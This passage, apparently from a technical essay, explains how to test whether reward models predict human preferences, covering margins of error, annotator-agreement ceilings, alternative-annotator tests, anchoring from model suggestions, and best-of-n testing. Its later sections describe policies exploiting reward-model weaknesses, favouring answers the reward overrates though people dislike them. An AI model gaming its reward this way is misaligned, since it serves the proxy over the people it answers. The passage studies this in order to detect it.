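One reason may be that developers have been improving the same few models against the same test. Of the 20 best models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) makes a similar argument about social bias, using models that scored between 83 and 95 on RewardBench. A developer who wants to know whether a reward model predicts people's preferences should therefore measure that directly.

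### How many labels, and from how many people?

If a reward model agrees with people on a share a of n independent labels, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n).

At 70% agreement, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points with 500 labels and 2 points with 2,000. But if only a tenth of those 2,000 labels concern medical advice, the margin for medical advice is about 6 points. A developer who cares about a particular topic therefore has to collect enough labels on that topic.

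An overall score can also hide complete failure on one part of a test. Suppose four fifths of a test concerns clarity and accuracy, and one fifth concerns contested values. A reward model that scores 75% on the first part and 50% on the second, no better than a coin flip, still averages 70%. Skywork-Reward-V2's best model averaged 84.1% on RewardBench 2, but scored 98.4% on staying on topic and 66.3% on following precise instructions.

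Published tests against human choices are often small. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models on between 120 and 376 human-labelled pairs per domain. On 200 miscellaneous pairs, one scored 71.5% and the other 65.5%. When two models take the same test, the margin for the difference between their scores is

1.96 × √((d − g²)/n),

where g is the difference and d is the share of pairs on which they chose different answers. Here the 6-point lead exceeds its margin only if d is below about 19%. On the 120 mathematics pairs, by contrast, the lead was nearly 17 points, which is much harder to put down to chance.

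These formulas assume independent labels. If 20 annotators each supply 100 labels, and the reward model's successes on one annotator's labels have a correlation of 0.05, the earlier correction for related observations reduces the effective sample size from 2,000 to about 340. The margin of error then grows from 2 points to 5. If 400 annotators supplied five labels each, the margin would be 2.2 points. Recruiting more annotators can therefore improve precision more than collecting more labels from the same people.

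A test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a developer tries 20 equally good versions of a reward model on 500 labels and keeps the best, luck alone could add nearly 4 points to its score, though less if the versions make mostly the same mistakes. The final measurement needs labels that were not used to choose the version. Chatbot Arena can supply new votes at any time, which Frick and colleagues see as protection against models that have already trained on the old ones.

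### What is the highest possible score?

Disagreement between people limits what a reward model can score, as it did on HH-RLHF, so a score of 70% can be better than it looks. If each annotator independently matches the majority view 80% of the time, two annotators agree on only 68% of comparisons, and a reward model tested on individual labels can score at most 80%. A model that scores 70% would match the majority view on about 83% of comparisons. If the test used the majority label from three people instead, the maximum score would rise to about 90%. The same reward model can therefore get different scores depending on how many people labelled each pair.

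Real comparisons vary in difficulty, which makes the ceiling harder to work out from average agreement. If annotators match the majority 95% of the time on half of the pairs and 65% on the rest, the ceiling is still 80%, but two annotators agree 72.5% of the time, rather than the 68% expected if every pair were equally difficult. A developer should therefore have several people label at least some of the pairs, and estimate the ceiling for easy and contested pairs separately. PPE Preference has one vote per pair, so we can't tell how close the best reward model's 77% is to the ceiling.

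### Can the model replace an annotator?

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) compare a model with individual people instead of a fixed score. Their test sets aside each annotator in turn and checks, for each item, whether the model or that annotator agrees with more of the remaining annotators. They recommend using at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

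Suppose the model does better than the first annotator on 10 of 100 comparisons, worse on 15, and equally well on 75. The model is then at least as good on 85% and the annotator on 90%. The test subtracts an allowance, ε, from the annotator's figure because models are cheaper than people, then checks whether the model's figure is significantly higher than the result. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for skilled annotators and 10 for crowdworkers. In this example, the model beats the annotator with an allowance of 20 points (p ≈ 0.002) but not with 10 (p ≈ 0.16). The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators after a correction for testing several of them.

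The allowance lets a model pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces, and the same verdicts can pass or fail depending on whether researchers call their annotators experts. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to justify the allowance and to report how well annotators agreed, since weak annotators can make the test easier to pass.

On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with at least one way of prompting it. No model passed on MT-Bench, the dataset closest to preference labelling, in which three experts compared chatbots' conversations. GPT-4o matched the majority of experts 68% of the time. Each expert judged only about 82 pairs on average, so the failure may partly reflect a lack of data.

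The original test works poorly when many people each label a few items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, 288 annotators rated ten pairs each, which was too few to test the model against any one of them. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by ignoring who gave each label. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the model's, and measures how much agreement changes. Agreement is scored on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and disagreement is 1 minus that score. The model passes if the evidence shows that any drop in agreement is smaller than a tenth of the human disagreement. For MultiPref, human agreement was 0.28, so disagreement was 0.72 and the permitted drop was about 0.07.

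With their default prompt, 18 recent models passed the test in 35% of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Choosing the best prompt for each raised this to 47%. The one dataset with known right answers suggests that the test's verdicts are sensible. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

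Models do better on both tests by matching what annotators have in common. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for choices between categories, the model that scores best on their measure always gives the majority's answer, so passing doesn't show that a model captures the range of people's judgments. On a dataset about the safety of conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the annotators, but three of those failed when compared with Latinx annotators alone. Omar and colleagues suggest testing each group separately. They also offer a stricter version of their test, which a model fails if its labels are much more uniform than people's.

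Neither test detects a mistake that the model shares with the annotators. Low human agreement causes another problem, because random labels do little harm to labels that are already close to random. In simulations, a random labeller began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend agreement of at least 0.2. Several of their preference datasets were below that level, including those for images (0.12) and synthetic speech (0.01).

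A model can also pass a test against human judgments while distorting the totals that researchers care about. Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing*, where a model classified teachers' comments. They ran the alternative annotator test on 100 comments, then used 400 more to check that the model's labels led to the same conclusions as human labels. An equivalent check for preferences would compare how often people and the model choose the longer or more agreeable answer.

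### Can annotators see a model's suggestion first?

These tests all need people who judge for themselves. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested what happens when annotators see a model's labels before giving their own. They recruited 410 crowdworkers to mark themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, in excerpts from community conversations. Some worked unaided, and others saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama.

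Without suggestions, the majority of five annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. When annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions, the majority chose 81–87%, depending on how the screen displayed them. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this. One theme, basing decisions on data, appeared 4 times in 200 excerpts without suggestions and 19 times with them. Annotators felt more confident with suggestions but didn't work faster.

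When the researchers then graded GPT-4 against the unaided labels, its F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken labels, was 0.47. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.79 against those from annotators who had seen its suggestions. Measuring agreement among annotators wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because the increase in agreement would look like an improvement in quality. The share of GPT-4's suggestions that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38% when the screen highlighted them in advance.

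The excerpts were hard to classify, and people may resist a bad suggestion more often when they choose between two answers. Some suggestions may also have correctly reminded annotators of a theme they had missed. But these labels can't be used to measure how well the model agrees with people, because its suggestions influenced the labels. The gold labels for SynPref-40M raise the same concern, since annotators made them with help from models. The SynPref-40M labels may be more accurate about code and facts, and so useful for training, but they are a poor independent standard for value-laden choices. For a test, annotators should see only the prompt and the two answers, with a search engine where facts matter, and commit to a choice before seeing any model's suggestion.

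### Testing the answers that people will see

Even a large, independent set of human labels usually tests ordinary answers, while optimizing against the reward model favors answers that it overrates. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers contain a phrase that gets the highest possible reward but that people dislike. In a random pair, exactly one answer has the phrase about 2% of the time, so the flaw lowers the reward model's accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. In best-of-16 sampling, at least one candidate has the phrase 15% of the time, and the reward model then picks it. With 100 candidates, this happens 63% of the time.

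PPE Correctness includes a version of this test, in which a reward model picks from up to 32 answers. On a set of programming problems, many reward models chose correct answers less often as the number of answers grew.

Frick and colleagues also measured how well benchmark scores predict what people think of a trained policy. Nine highly ranked reward models each chose among 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used DPO to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each model's choices. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which. On the site's rating scale, the best policy would beat the original Llama about 55% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error.

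Scores on RewardBench correlated negatively with these ratings. Accuracy on PPE Preference had a correlation of 0.77, which rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories. This is another reason not to rely on an average, since a policy can exploit any weak area.

The 0.77 is uncertain because with nine policies the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and because the researchers compared many measures before identifying the best. The test votes, most of the training prompts and the final ratings all came from Chatbot Arena. The experiment is good evidence that asking a population about ordinary answers helps predict what that population will think of a trained policy, but it doesn't show that Arena votes would predict the views of, say, patients using a medical assistant.

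Malik and colleagues tested many more reward models but used no human judges. Across 113 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling, measured on standard benchmarks such as mathematics and coding tests. The link was much weaker in reinforcement learning with 17 reward models. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, while some with higher scores did worse because they were built on a different model from the policy. *UXBench Pro* (2026) cites another benchmark, RMB, as evidence that accuracy on pairs only weakly predicts the quality of later alignment.

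A developer therefore has to test the reward model with the policy it will be used with. The cheapest way is to sample sets of 4, 16 and 64 answers to each prompt, take the answer the reward model scores highest in each set, and have people compare it with a random answer from the same policy. If people's preference for the top-scoring answers levels off or falls as the reward keeps rising, the policy's answers are being optimized past the point where the reward tracks human judgment. About 400 comparisons for each set size give a margin of error of 5 percentage points, but an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55% requires nearly 800. Prediction-powered inference can reduce these numbers if a model judge's ratings closely match people's.

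Best-of-n sampling can only select answers that the policy already writes, but training can make rare answers common. People should therefore also judge the policy at several points during training. Comparing it with a second policy, trained the same way but with a reward model built on human labels, would show whether the generated labels caused any decline in quality.

### Which test supports which claim?

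The four senses of "encodes human values" require different evidence. The table gives a reasonable minimum for each, with sample sizes based on the margins above.

| Claim | Adequate test | What to compare it with | Not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| It predicts people's choices | About 2,000 independent human labels from many annotators, with about 500 for each topic that matters | The ceiling estimated from pairs that several people labelled | A benchmark of correct answers, or labels from people who saw a model's verdict |
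| It prefers answers for the features people care about | Human choices between answers that differ in one feature, and between answers where a value and its usual surface feature conflict | How often people choose each feature | High overall accuracy, or plausible written reasons |
| It represents how people differ | Several labels per pair from each relevant group, compared with the shares the reward model predicts | How well each group's members agree with each other | Passing the alternative annotator test on pooled labels |
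| It holds up under optimisation | Blind human comparisons of best-of-n choices as n grows, and of the trained policy at several stages | Random answers from the same policy, and a policy trained with human labels | Accuracy on ordinary answers, however many labels |

For the third claim, the developer needs to check predicted shares as well as rankings. Among pairs where the reward model gives one answer a 60% chance of being preferred, about 60% of people should choose that answer. A model can pass this check and still be wrong about which people prefer which answer, so the developer has to repeat it within each group.

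Testing whether a reward model predicts held-out human judgments may be enough if the model is used only to discard the worst training examples. Before training a policy against it, developers would learn more from a few hundred human judgments of the answers it selects than from another thousand labels on ordinary pairs.
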